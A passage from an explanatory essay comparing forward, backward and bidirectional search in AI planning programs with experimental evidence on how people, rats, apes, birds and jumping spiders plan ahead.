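The two halves also have to meet. According to *3.8 Search Refinements*, from the same textbook as the coffee robot, if both halves follow single paths as deep as they go, they will probably pass each other. If both instead explore all the short paths before any longer ones, they are certain to meet, but the program must store many situations and keep checking for a match between them.

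Most serious search programs don't try everything in any case. The standard method, A*, gives each situation n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

and explores the lowest scores first. Here g(n) is the cost of getting to n (not the goal set above), and h(n) is an estimate, or *heuristic*, of the remaining cost to the goal. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, A* finds a cheapest plan. A good estimate already removes most of the million sequences, so there is less left for a bidirectional search to save.

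Researchers long doubted that adding a backward search was worthwhile when the forward search already had a good estimate. One earlier analysis predicted that it would be counterproductive on problems where the forward search explored most of its situations before the halfway point. *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search* (2024) tested this prediction on two classic puzzles. The forward search met that condition in 19 of 20 Towers of Hanoi problems and in every 15-puzzle problem that used the same kind of estimate, yet the bidirectional search explored fewer situations in all of those problems.

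Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, cite improvements of up to tenfold for the best bidirectional method. When they allowed plans somewhat worse than optimal, however, the best algorithm depended on the conditions. These puzzles also suit backward search unusually well because, unlike most errands, they have one exact end position and every move is reversible.

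The number of options can also differ between the two directions. Ruml, in *Lecture 17, CS 730*, uses a shopping trip that must end at home with a drill, milk and bananas. If the shops stock 10,000 products, a shopper reasoning forward could consider buying any of them, but one reasoning backward from having milk needs to consider only buying milk. UT Austin's *Forward vs. Backward Search* explains more generally that starting from the goal fixes many details that a forward search would leave open. With 3 relevant actions per step instead of 10, a backward search for a 6-step plan examines at most 3⁶ = 729 sequences, fewer than the bidirectional search needed. But if many routes lead to the goal and few lead out of the starting point, forward search has the advantage.

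A planner that knows a place in the middle can also get the saving from meeting in the middle without searching backward. *3.8 Search Refinements* calls such places islands. Someone going from a room on one floor to a room on another can first find the lift, then take it to the right floor, then find the room. If Anna knows a situation that every good plan passes through after 3 steps, she can search forward to that point and then from there to the goal, again checking about 2,000 sequences in total. Choosing the island is difficult, and a bad choice can make the problem harder or even impossible to solve.

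### Where backward search fails

Many goals leave almost everything open. For example, "the letter is posted" doesn't specify where Anna is, whether she has cash left, or whether it is raining. If a goal leaves 20 yes-or-no facts open, it covers 2²⁰ situations, just over a million. A search that goes backward from complete situations must pick one of these, and as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, it may have to abandon its choice if that situation can't be reached from the start. Regression avoids this by working with a partial description that covers all the acceptable situations at once. However, it is harder to estimate how far such a description is from the start, or to notice when the search has already covered the same situations under a slightly different description.

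Other goals are easy to recognise but hard to describe. Anna may know a pleasant flat when she sees one, but no action has "pleasant flat" among the facts it adds. Similarly, a chess program can easily check whether a position is checkmate, but it can't practically list every possible checkmate and work back from each. Sometimes the planner is looking for the end state itself. An architect who could fully describe the finished building would already have done most of the design. In these cases it makes more sense to generate possibilities and test them.

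Backward search can also pursue subgoals that can't be reached. Suppose the coffee robot must hold coffee in the office, but can pick it up only in the coffee shop. If the program treats "in the shop" and "in the office" as unrelated facts, regression through the pick-up action gives a subgoal in which the robot is in both places at once. The program may then spend a long time working out how to get there. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (2022) calls these situations spurious. A planner can filter many of them out with a list of facts that can't be true together, but it may not find every conflict. Forward search avoids this problem because it starts from a real situation and considers only what can follow from it, though it wastes effort on situations irrelevant to the goal.

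Uncertain results cause a different difficulty. Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* defines regression as finding the weakest condition that guarantees the desired result, and extends the definition to actions with several possible outcomes. But a guarantee is often too much to require. If the cash machine is sometimes empty, no condition Anna can observe guarantees that one visit will produce cash, and a planner that required certainty would reject a sensible trip. The planner needs a way to allow for a second attempt, or to weigh the chance of success against the effort of trying.

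### Why planning programs mostly search forward

In *Revisiting Regression in Planning*, a paper that tried to revive backward search, Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues (2013) wrote that researchers had mostly abandoned it over the previous decade. The main reason, according to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), is that backward search works with sets of situations, for which good estimates are hard to design, even though it usually has fewer actions to consider.

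Forward planners still use the goal when they estimate how many steps remain. One successful method computes this estimate as if actions never deleted anything. In that simplified world Anna keeps her cash after buying the stamp, so posting the letter and having cash for the bus take 3 steps: drawing cash, buying the stamp and posting the letter. The real plan takes 4. The estimate is wrong but quick to compute, and it can help identify which of several situations is closest to the goal. A planner can compute it for each situation it reaches and explore the most promising ones first.

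The planner HSP worked like this in the late 1990s, and it spent most of its time recomputing the estimate for every situation. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe two ways to avoid this. HSP's own developers built a version that searched backward, so that all its estimates started from the initial situation and the program could compute them in advance. Another planner, GRT, kept the forward search but computed the estimates backward from the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel's FF recomputed the estimate every time, as HSP had, and still outperformed the others. They credit most of the difference to FF's search strategy and to considering only the actions that seemed helpful based on the simplified plan.

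FF uses some backward reasoning. To build the simplified plan, it works forward until all the goal facts have appeared, then traces back from them to find which actions were needed. But this short trace only guides the forward search that finds the real plan.

*Duality in STRIPS planning* (Suda, 2013) shows how to convert a STRIPS problem into a "dual" problem, where searching forward is the same as searching backward through the original. The dual problem tracks the facts that a subgoal leaves open instead of the facts it requires. When Anna regresses through posting the letter, "letter posted" is added to the open facts, and "has letter" and "has stamp" are removed, just as a forward action might add one fact and delete two others.

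The two directions are formally interchangeable in these simple problems, but they perform very differently in practice. Suda collected 1,564 problems from planning competitions and gave three planners up to three minutes on each problem and on its dual. LAMA, the winner of the 2011 competition, solved 1,192 of the originals and only 175 of the duals. FF solved 1,009 originals and 136 duals. A third planner, which turned each problem into a large logical formula, solved 1,114 originals and 329 duals. The competition problems describe the start completely and the goal only in part, which favours forward search, and researchers had been tuning their estimates on similar problems for years. Suda's figures can't separate these two explanations, but they suggest that the success of forward planners depends on the kinds of problems people give them, and that backward search might do better on other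 kinds.

### Passing value backward

It is also possible to work from the goal without ever choosing a sequence of actions. *Value iteration* gives every situation a number, its expected cost to the goal, and keeps updating these numbers until they settle. The goal itself costs 0. Every other situation costs as much as its best action plus whatever remains afterwards:

cost(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of [cost of a + average cost of the situations a may lead to]

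The average weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose posting the letter takes Anna 2 minutes, buying a stamp 5 and withdrawing cash 10. If she has the letter and a stamp, she is 2 minutes from the goal. With the letter and cash, she is 5 + 2 = 7 minutes away, and with the letter and a card, 10 + 7 = 17. The numbers spread back from the goal, as they did for the rat in the maze, but value iteration uses a world model, so Anna can calculate them without taking any of the actions.

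This method also handles the unreliable cash machine. If each 10-minute attempt succeeds half the time and Anna tries again after a failure, her average remaining time when she has only the letter and card is 10 + ½ × 7 + ½ × (the same time again). Starting from a guess of 0, successive updates give 13.5, 20.25 and 23.625 minutes, and eventually settle at 27. She needs two attempts on average, which take 20 minutes, and then 7 more minutes. If her sister could give her a stamp after a 20-minute walk, that route would take 22 minutes in total, and she should take it.

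The result is a policy, since in each situation Anna takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If something unexpected happens, she looks up the new situation. But the method needs a number for every situation, and there may be far too many to store. The whole table also has to change when the goal does. Someone with only the finished table would act sensibly after almost any setback on the way to the postbox, but would still head there after deciding not to send the letter.

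Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a mind with too many options to check needs a way to get from the goal to subgoals or actions. The planning programs support this, since none of them would get far on a large problem by trying everything. But they don't show that the search itself must run backward. FF uses the goal to compare situations while it searches forward, and value iteration uses it to fill in a table. The claim that general intelligence requires planning backward is more plausible if it means only that a planner must represent the goal well enough to tell which situations are closer to it, and have a world model good enough to predict how to reach them. That version is harder to test, because a brain or a trained network could plan without containing any chain of steps that runs back from the goal.

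## Whether brains search backward

People can work backward from a goal, and they seem to do it more when that direction leaves fewer possibilities to consider. The evidence for other animals is weaker. Recordings show that rats' brain activity can replay a route in reverse, but this usually happens after the rat has arrived and may have more to do with learning than with choosing where to go next.

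### People

In the puzzle Rush Hour, the player slides other cars out of the way so that a red car can leave the board. Olieslagers and colleagues recruited 42 people online and offered them 70 of these puzzles, with shortest solutions of 5 to 14 moves. If a blue car blocks the red one, the player can move the blue car down into free space, or up after moving two other cars. Reasoning back from the red car gives a tree of subgoals whose branches end in moves the player can make immediately.

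Participants chose one of those moves about 80 per cent of the time when they were far from a solution and about 90 per cent when they were close. A player moving at random would have chosen them much less often. People also preferred moves that took fewer steps of reasoning to find. To capture this, the researchers built a model player that has a fixed chance, at each subgoal, of abandoning the chain and moving at random. The best-fitting chance averaged 7 per cent. At that rate, the model completes a chain of five subgoals about 70 per cent of the time (0.93⁵) and a chain of ten just under half the time. The model predicted people's moves better than a "Eureka" model, which moves at random until it is within a certain distance of the solution and then plays almost perfectly.

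But the Eureka model is a weak comparison, because it assumes that anyone far from a solution moves blindly. A stronger one would be a model that searches forward using a rough estimate of how badly blocked the red car is. Most of its moves would probably also come from the tree, since the tree contains nearly every move that helps to clear an obstacle. So the experiment is good evidence that people attend to what stands between them and the goal, but weaker evidence that they find their moves by reasoning backward.

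Sharp and Eldar separated the two directions more cleanly in *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024). Participants watched sequences of emojis and learned which ones tended to lead to which. Later they had to choose actions that would lead to a particular emoji, now worth a large reward, and got no feedback on their choices.

The method relies on an error that backward prediction can cause. In a simplified version, a participant starts 80 times from a cat, which leads to a trident half the time, and 20 times from a tree, which leads to a trident 90 per cent of the time. If the trident is worth money, the tree is the better choice. A participant who predicts forward compares 90 per cent with 50 and picks the tree. But the trident followed the cat 40 times and the tree only 18 times, so a participant who starts from the trident and recalls what usually came before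 it will pick the cat.

In six experiments with 1,299 people, participants predicted backward when possible outcomes outnumbered starting points, and forward when starting points outnumbered outcomes. The pattern held whether participants had to plan one action or two to reach the reward. *Why people predict backward or forward*, Sharp and Eldar's informal account of the work, compares the case with more outcomes to a maze on paper with many dead ends and one route to the exit. Tracing the route back from the exit avoids the dead ends.

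This is the best evidence that people sometimes think backward from a goal, because forward prediction would not produce the bias. However, the chains were very short, and participants had learned them through many repetitions. Backward search includes recalling what usually came before a trident, but that recall doesn't require inventing a subgoal, as Anna did when she thought of asking her neighbour for milk. The test could also miss some backward prediction, because someone who accounted for how often each starting point had occurred would make the same choices as a forward predictor.

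### Rats, monkeys and chimpanzees

In a common experiment, a rat learns that a tone comes with pellets and a light comes with sugar water. Separately, it learns that one lever gives pellets and another gives sugar water. When the tone sounds in a later test where neither lever produces anything, the rat presses the pellet lever more, but not the other one. Afsardeir and Keramati propose that the tone reminds the rat of pellets, and the rat then works back from the pellets to the lever.

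They simulated 120 rats that had to approach a lever, press it, go to the food tray and eat. Rats that searched backward, or in both directions at once, reproduced the effect of the tone. Rats that searched only forward did not, because their search started from where they stood, with or without the tone, and often stopped before reaching food.

This result depends on assuming that a cue starts a backward search from its food but has no comparable effect on forward search. In another model, the tone is a sign that pellets are available, which explains the basic effect without backward search. That model does not easily explain why real rats pressed the sugar water lever more when the tone came with a signal that there would be no pellets. Afsardeir and Keramati reproduce this finding by assuming that one search in three starts from the wrong food. Most searches then start from the missing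 pellets and change nothing, while the rest start from sugar water and favour its lever. The same assumption predicts that this effect should be weaker than a related one, but the rats' behaviour did not confirm this.

A more serious problem is that the tone still prompts rats to press the lever after experimenters have made the pellets unpleasant. A backward search from disgusting pellets would carry a low value back to the lever, so the tone should lose this effect. Afsardeir and Keramati acknowledge that their model can't explain the result. They propose backward search as the mechanism behind an older theory, which holds that the thought of pellets prompts the response that used to earn them. But a simple learned link between the thought and the response could produce the effect without a search, and it would not depend on whether the rat still wanted the pellets.

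Rats can at least use information they received in reverse order. In 1966 Pritchatt and Holding carried rats through a branching maze from the ends to the start. The rats later found their way from the start to a chosen end better than rats with no experience of the maze. They might have planned backward, using the connections in the order they had learned them, or reversed those connections and planned forward. Carrying rats through the maze from start to end worked even better.

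Researchers in Georgia tested four chimpanzees and three capuchin monkeys on 192 computer mazes. The animals used a joystick to steer a cursor past up to five choice points, with the whole maze in view. The researchers reasoned that an animal that planned its choices forward would make more mistakes late in the maze, while one that traced the route back from the goal would make more mistakes early. The chimpanzees chose wrongly only 14 per cent of the time, and they erred more often at choices farther from the goal. One of the capuchins also did best at the last choice.

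That matches the prediction for backward planning, but it also fits a chimpanzee that looks one or two choices ahead of the cursor. Such an animal can follow the whole remaining route only when it is near the goal. The capuchins seem to have used a simpler method, often just heading for the goal. They chose wrongly 54 per cent of the time where the correct path first led away from the goal or a wrong path ended close to it, but only 24 per cent of the time elsewhere. The chimpanzees did equally well at both kinds of choice.

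### Sequences in the hippocampus

*Place cells* in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is in a particular place, so a rat running along a track activates them in order. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when a rat paused at the food at the end of a run, the same cells fired again in reverse order within a fraction of a second. This *reverse replay* looks like a search that starts at the food and works back. Afsardeir and Keramati cite it, along with similar recordings from people solving a multi-step problem, as proof that the brain can retrieve a sequence in reverse.

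However, a rat that planned its route backward would need the reverse sequences before it set off, and most of them occur after it arrives. In 2007 Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found that 395 of 464 reverse sequences came at the far end of the track, after a run, while 841 of 887 forward sequences came at the start, before a run.

The neural activity that most resembles planning runs forward. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at once from rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The four rats alternated between looking for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a home well, which moved each day. When a rat paused away from home, its place cells often fired in a sequence that ran from its own position to the home well. These sequences lasted about a tenth of a second and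 matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home started from a new place, so the rats were not simply replaying an earlier trip.

Pfeiffer and Foster's arena had no obstacles, so their experiment did not test whether such sequences could follow a detour. Widloski and Foster later put movable barriers in a rat's way and found that replays quickly came to follow paths around them, even after more than 90 rearrangements. The place cells mostly kept responding to the same places, so the new routes did not come from the rats forming a new map each time.

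### Replay as a way of learning

Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that forward and reverse replay both serve to update the stored values of actions. The rat in the two-turn maze, with food worth 10 at the end, shows why the order matters. Suppose it updates both values by replaying its first run once. In forward order, it updates the early turn while the final turn is still valued at 0, so the early turn stays at 0 and the final turn rises to 5. In reverse order, the final turn rises to 5 first, and the early turn then moves halfway to 5, reaching 2.5. Without replay, the early turn reached that value only on the second run.

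As *Exploring replay* explains, Mattar and Daw rank possible updates by gain multiplied by need. Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from a visit to a place if the update improves its choice there. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that place, with sooner visits counting for more. After unexpected food, there is a large gain from updating the step just before it, and that update creates a gain from updating the step before that, so replay runs in reverse. Before a run, need is greatest just ahead of the animal, and replay tends to run forward.

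Rats produce more reverse replay after an unusually large reward and less when a reward disappears, while forward replay hardly changes. They also replay the path to a place where they were shocked, and then avoid it. Both findings fit the theory, which treats learning what to avoid as being as useful as learning what to seek. But the theory identifies the most valuable updates without explaining how a brain could find them. Measuring the gain from an update seems to require working out its result first.

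Replay may have other explanations. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* also connects replay to the difference between expected and actual reward, but lists novelty and frequency of experience among other likely influences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains forward and backward replay through associations between memories, without assuming that the purpose of replay is to improve behaviour.

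If Mattar and Daw are right, reverse replay is closer to value iteration than to Anna working out how to post a letter. The rat can follow the updated values the next day without thinking about food.

### Does replay guide the next choice?

Even the forward sequences may not be plans for immediate use. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of experiments on rodents, found "only marginal evidence" that replay helps an animal make its current decision. The reviewers think it more likely that replay lets the animal learn from imagined experience for later use and marks memories to be stored during sleep. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes an experiment in which rats tended to replay places that had once held a reward or that they had not visited recently, and the content of the replays was unrelated to their next choice.

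In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that after a rat stops, its replays avoid the path it has just run. This could partly explain why the sequences Pfeiffer and Foster recorded matched the future path better than the past one, since a sequence that avoids the past path has fewer other directions to take. It would not explain why so many of those sequences ended at the home well.

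The link between replay and choice may also depend on whether the animal has something to work out. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* followed rats after the larger reward had moved to the other side of a maze. Replays predicted a rat's next choice in the period just before it changed its preference, but not on an earlier day, when the rewards had changed but the rat was not yet about to switch. In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After the outcome, people instead replayed paths they had taken less often recently. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to learn a new home well every day, so planning would have helped them too. This possibility makes the conflicting results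 easier to reconcile, though no experiment has compared all of these conditions directly.

### The order of firing and the order of reasoning

A reversed sequence could have several causes that involve no reasoning from a goal. Cells for the places nearest the rat may fire first because its surroundings stimulate them most strongly, and cells for more distant places may follow. The sequence could also be a memory, or a plan for the return journey, since a rat that runs back and forth along a track will next cover the same ground in reverse. Experimenters can often rule out a return plan on a track because many place cells there respond to only one direction of travel, but this is harder in an open arena.

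Afsardeir and Keramati suggest a better test: looking for sequences that start at the goal and run back toward the rat while it hesitates at a choice point. To count as reasoning from a goal, these sequences should also start from a different place when the rat's goal changes, and disrupting them should make its choices worse.

Forward sequences are ambiguous too, because a brain could work out a route in one order and then play it in another. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* (Penny, Zeidman and Burgess, 2013) describes a model of navigation in which a forward pass finds a series of places that leads to the goal, and a backward pass then refines the route and works out the movements needed to follow it.

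The brain may also work on every step at once. When monkeys prepared to steer a cursor through a maze, different cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represented the first, second and third movements at the same time. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, reproduced this with a model that has a separate group of simulated cells for each step. The groups exchange signals in both directions until they converge on a route from start to goal. In the simulations, the first movement settled soonest, even though information about the goal has to pass back through the later steps to reach it. Someone who saw only the order in which the movements settled might therefore wrongly conclude that the model searched forward.

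## Planning several steps or a day ahead in animals

Another way to find out how far ahead an animal plans is to give it a problem in which it can't undo a bad first move. In 1970 the German zoologist Jürgen Döhl described such a test with a chimpanzee called Julia. He put food in a locked box. The key to that box lay in a second locked box, the key to the second lay in a third, and so on through a chain of five boxes. Another chain of five ended in an empty box. Julia could see into all the boxes, and she had to start by choosing between two keys, one for each chain. She learned to pick the key that led to the food.

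Döhl changed the arrangement for every trial, so Julia couldn't succeed by repeating earlier choices. A learner that stored only a value for each key, like the rat with its lever, would have done no better than chance. Julia had to follow the keys from box to box with her eyes before she touched anything.

Yudkowsky cites the experiment as evidence that chimpanzees can chain backward from a goal. It does show that Julia looked ahead, but she could have either traced the keys back from the food or followed each key forward to the end. With only two chains, neither method takes much work. Yudkowsky also writes of "chimpanzees" and gives no success rate, although the result comes from one animal with unusual experience. *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (Völter and Call, 2014) describes related work in which Julia used a magnet to pull a metal ring through a maze.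 She learned to spend up to 75 seconds tracing the way to the exit before her first move, and after 2,215 trials she did about as well as biology students who were new to the task.

In 2007 Yudkowsky added that, as far as he knew, no species outside the primates could solve Döhl's problem. Birds have since solved several problems that look just as long. But an animal can complete a long series of steps without foresight if it can see what to do next at each step, so the number of steps matters less than whether the animal has to choose the first one correctly.

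### Getting the first move right

In *A novel test of planning ability*, Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013) compared the two situations directly. They gave bonobos and orangutans an upright box with eight paddles on three levels. When an ape turned the paddle that held a piece of food, the food rolled off towards the bottom, where only one of four openings let it out. In one experiment, the apes had to set one or two other paddles before touching the one with the food, and both species did badly. In the other, they could always begin with the food and deal with each paddle as the food reached it, and most managed up to three correct turns in a row.

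This suggests that apes plan as they go. But Tecwyn and colleagues point out that the harder version also required the apes to leave visible food alone while they worked on something else. An ape that knew which paddles to set might still have grabbed at the food.

Völter and Call found somewhat more foresight. They tested 12 apes from all four great ape species in an upright maze, where the animals pushed a reward along each level and let it drop through a gap. Traps blocked some gaps, and a gap that looked safe might drop the reward onto a level with no safe way down. The maze had 24 different layouts, so the apes could not memorise a route. Without any training, the younger apes considered up to two later choices before making the current one, as five-year-old children did. Older apes planned less. Here too, the apes' main difficulty was resisting a tempting move.

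Two steps is more than most earlier experiments had found. In one, a chimpanzee called Ai touched three numerals on a screen in ascending order. On some trials, the computer swapped the positions of the remaining two as soon as she touched the lowest. Ai then slowed down and made more mistakes, which suggests that she had already chosen her next target. Other researchers repeated the result with three more chimpanzees, but swapping numerals later in the sequence did not disturb them, so they had probably not planned that far. Völter and Call conclude from such studies that even heavily trained primates planned only about one step ahead. Julia's performance with five boxes is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, though her long experience may explain it.

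An animal may be able to plan a whole sequence of actions even when it doesn't. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave children and young adults a problem that required two tools. The adults solved it, but even they struggled to choose both tools before starting. People also work things out as they go, especially when a mistake has minor consequences, and no one concludes from this that they can't plan two steps ahead.

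### Crows, cockatoos and spiders

New Caledonian crows use sticks in the wild to pull insects out of holes. In 2007 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave some of them a short stick that couldn't reach a piece of meat in a hole, and put a longer stick behind bars. Crows used the short stick to get the long one and the long one to get the meat. Two years later Joanna Wimpenny and colleagues reported crows that used three tools in sequence. In 2012 Martin-Ordas and two colleagues extended the task to great apes, which used up to five tools.

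An animal can complete these sequences without picturing the end result. Suppose a crow has often used long sticks to get food and has come to value having one. When it sees a long stick out of reach, it will try to get it, just as it would try to get food. Once it has the stick, it sees the meat and uses the stick to reach it, as it has done before. The crow has solved two familiar problems one after the other, and it may not have planned the sequence even though it looks planned to an onlooker.

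In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues made this explanation less likely by using walls to keep a crow at one stage from seeing the others. The crows had to remember which tool and which apparatus lay behind each wall, and use one object to get the next. They also had to ignore a tool or apparatus that was no use for the problem. The researchers concluded that crows could plan three actions ahead. But a crow that goes to the wrong place can usually turn round and try another, so a bad first move matters less than it did in Döhl's task.

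The longest sequence of steps completed by a bird requires the least foresight. *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (Auersperg, Kacelnik and Von Bayern, 2013) tested ten Goffin's cockatoos on a box of food held shut by five different devices, each of which blocked the next. One bird that had never seen the box or a demonstration opened all five within its first five sessions, each of up to 20 minutes. Five others succeeded after watching a trained bird or learning the locks a few at a time. Only one device would move at any moment, so a persistent bird that pulled at everything would find each in turn, and no mistake could prevent it from succeeding.

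The original task could be solved without a plan, but the cockatoos' later behaviour is more relevant to planning. When the experimenters removed devices, changed their order or made them useless, the birds often ignored a device that no longer held anything shut. A bird that had learned a fixed routine would have kept going through it. So the cockatoos seem to have noticed which device was blocking which, and this is part of what a planner needs to know.

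Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, have to choose a route before they set off. In an experiment published in 2016, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The tower stood in water, which these spiders avoid, so the only dry routes were two roundabout walkways, one to each box. A spider lost sight of the prey when it climbed down, and sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

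The spider must have stored something about the prey or the route before leaving the tower, which is real foresight about a detour. But the method may be very simple. Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew watched where *Portia* spiders pointed their main eyes while they looked over possible routes, and proposed that a spider follows a horizontal edge away from the prey and turns its gaze back if the edge comes to a gap. A spider that did this would trace a route backward from its goal, as backward search does, without knowing about causes, tools or anything else except walkways.

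| Task | Must the first move be right? |
|---|---|
| Julia's two chains of boxes | Yes. One of the two keys leads to nothing. |
| Paddles set before the food moves | Yes. Food that rolls to a closed opening is lost. |
| Upright maze with traps | Often. A safe gap can lead to a blocked level. |
| Crows with hidden tools | Partly. A crow can go back and try again. |
| Apes with five tools | No. Each tool makes the next one reachable. |
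| Cockatoos with five locks | No. Only one lock will move at a time. |
| Spiders choosing a walkway | Yes. The prey is out of sight after the start. |

Yudkowsky's remark is still right in a narrow sense, because none of the bird experiments gave the birds a single irreversible choice between two unfamiliar chains of objects, and the spiders chose between routes instead. But the wider suggestion that only primates look ahead before acting seems wrong.

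### Needs the animal does not have yet

Julia wanted the food while she was studying the boxes, but Anna may not want milk when she buys it in the evening for the next day's breakfast. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* is that only people can act for a future need they don't currently feel. It is named after Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, and the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler.

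Doris Bischof-Köhler explained the idea in an essay for *Mannheimer Forum* (Vollmer, Vosberg and colleagues, 1991), a German collection of writing on science. Wild chimpanzees carry stones to places that have nuts but no good stones for cracking them, so they prepare for something not in front of them. She thought they do this only because they already want nuts. In her view, an ape acts on its strongest present drive and can use its imagination only to serve that drive, while people can set a present drive aside and consider what they will want later. A hunter has to leave before the family is hungry, because finding prey takes time, and someone tending a fire has to gather wood before the cold sets in.

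Squirrels store nuts by instinct and need not picture the winter, so they aren't evidence against the hypothesis. Anecdotes don't settle much either. The primatologist Frans de Waal described a zoo chimpanzee, Franje, who gathered the straw from her cage one November morning and carried it outside to make a nest, before she could have felt how cold it was there. She may have foreseen being cold, but a chimpanzee could carry straw for too many other reasons to be sure.

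The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a cleaner test, based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a birthday party where everyone else is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. A person or animal passes the *spoon test* by remembering a particular past event, imagining a future one and acting now to prepare for it (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026, *Time in mind*). Tulving also specified that the need must arise in a different place or context, so that the preparation couldn't just be part of a familiar routine.

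### Saving tools and tokens

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published a version of the spoon test with five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. Then the experimenters blocked the apparatus and left out eight tools, only two of which would work. The apes had to go to a waiting room, and a keeper cleared away any tools they left behind. An hour later they could return, but an ape could get the grapes only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, and two of the best performers also did it after an overnight wait of about 14 hours.

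Ravens can also choose objects they will need later. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to swap a token for food with a person. The experimenters then offered a tray of objects when neither the box nor the person was there. The ravens usually took the stone or token and used it when they got the chance, whether 15 minutes or 17 hours later. They often passed up a small treat on the same tray to get the useful object. Ravens don't open boxes with stones or trade tokens in the wild, so an inherited habit of hiding food can't easily explain these results.

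The delays in these experiments are long, but the animal's need hardly changes. An ape that likes grapes when it picks up the tool still likes them the next morning. Bischof-Köhler could accept all of these results and say that the animals were acting on a desire they already had.

Some experiments have tried to test whether animals act on a future need rather than a present one. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* lists chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and squirrel monkeys as species that seem to anticipate future needs. The squirrel monkeys could choose between one date and four. Eating dates makes them thirsty, and the experimenters returned their water much sooner if they chose one. Over repeated trials, monkeys that were not yet thirsty came to choose the single date more often. They may have foreseen their thirst, or they may only have learned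 that taking four dates tends to lead to an unpleasant result.

From 1997, a male chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo collected stones from the moat around his island and piled them on the side facing the visitors, hours before he threw them at people. Zookeepers found five such piles, and the next year he began breaking pieces off the concrete to add to them. According to *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, he was calm while gathering the stones and agitated when throwing them, so his mood at the time can't easily explain the gathering. But other researchers have questioned the interpretation. The behavior wasn't observed in a controlled experiment, and nobody can now reconstruct what he had learned from the first stones he happened to have at hand.

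### Whether the tool has simply become valuable

The main objection to the tool and token experiments, as to the one with the crow and the long stick, is that the animal may pick up the right object because it likes having it, rather than because it plans to use it. By the time of the test, it has used that object to get food many times and has never got anything from the others. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* reports that the apes in the earlier experiments did nothing to protect their tools from loss or theft, and often lost them. This is another reason for doubt, since apes thinking about getting grapes the next day might have been more careful. The orangutan in the title did hang its tool up, but its behavior can't show what the other apes were thinking.

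In 2018 the Swedish biologist Johan Lind showed with a computer model how far this explanation can go. His simulated animals learn by the rule that raised the value of pressing a lever, but with one important addition. They store a value for *things* as well as for actions, and getting a valued thing counts as a reward in itself:

new value of picking it up = old value + α × (value of the stone − old value)

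Suppose a simulated raven has used the stone three times and got food each time. With the same numbers as for the rat's lever, the stone is now worth 8.75. If the raven then picks up the stone with no box in sight, the value of picking it up rises from 0 to 0.5 × 8.75 = 4.375, although no food has appeared. Objects that never led to food stay at 0. The raven will therefore tend to choose the stone over the other objects, and over a treat worth 3.

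The delay doesn't affect this choice, because the reward for picking up the stone is having it, which is immediate. The raven doesn't need to think about whether the box will return in 15 minutes or 17 hours. When the box returns, seeing it together with the stone prompts the action that worked in training. Lind simulated the training and tests from both the ape and raven experiments, and his model chose the useful objects at rates similar to those of the real animals. The model also passed up the treat, which looked like self-control.

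So a raven can pass these tests without foresight, although that doesn't prove that real ravens lack it, because a model can match an animal's choices without working the way the animal does. Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out the possibility that apes carried tools only because tools had become rewarding. In one of their experiments there was no apparatus, and the apes got a reward just for coming back with the right tool. They did worse, which would be odd if the tools' learned value were the whole explanation. But in the other experiments, seeing the apparatus might have prompted the apes to take a tool, as the tone prompted rats to press a lever.

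Earlier researchers had found that chimpanzees would save tools for later but failed to save tokens to exchange for food. *Great apes can defer exchange* repeated the exchange task and got better results. It also argues that neither learned cues nor fixed instincts easily account for such behaviour.

The best way to answer Lind is with an experiment in which an object's value depends on what the animal will face later. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) describes such an experiment. A crow saw an apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, with the apparatus out of reach, it chose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could use the object it had chosen. Which tool was useful depended on which apparatus the crow had seen, and the alternatives included tools that had been useful before and a small piece of food. The crows chose the right tool for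 the apparatus they had seen.

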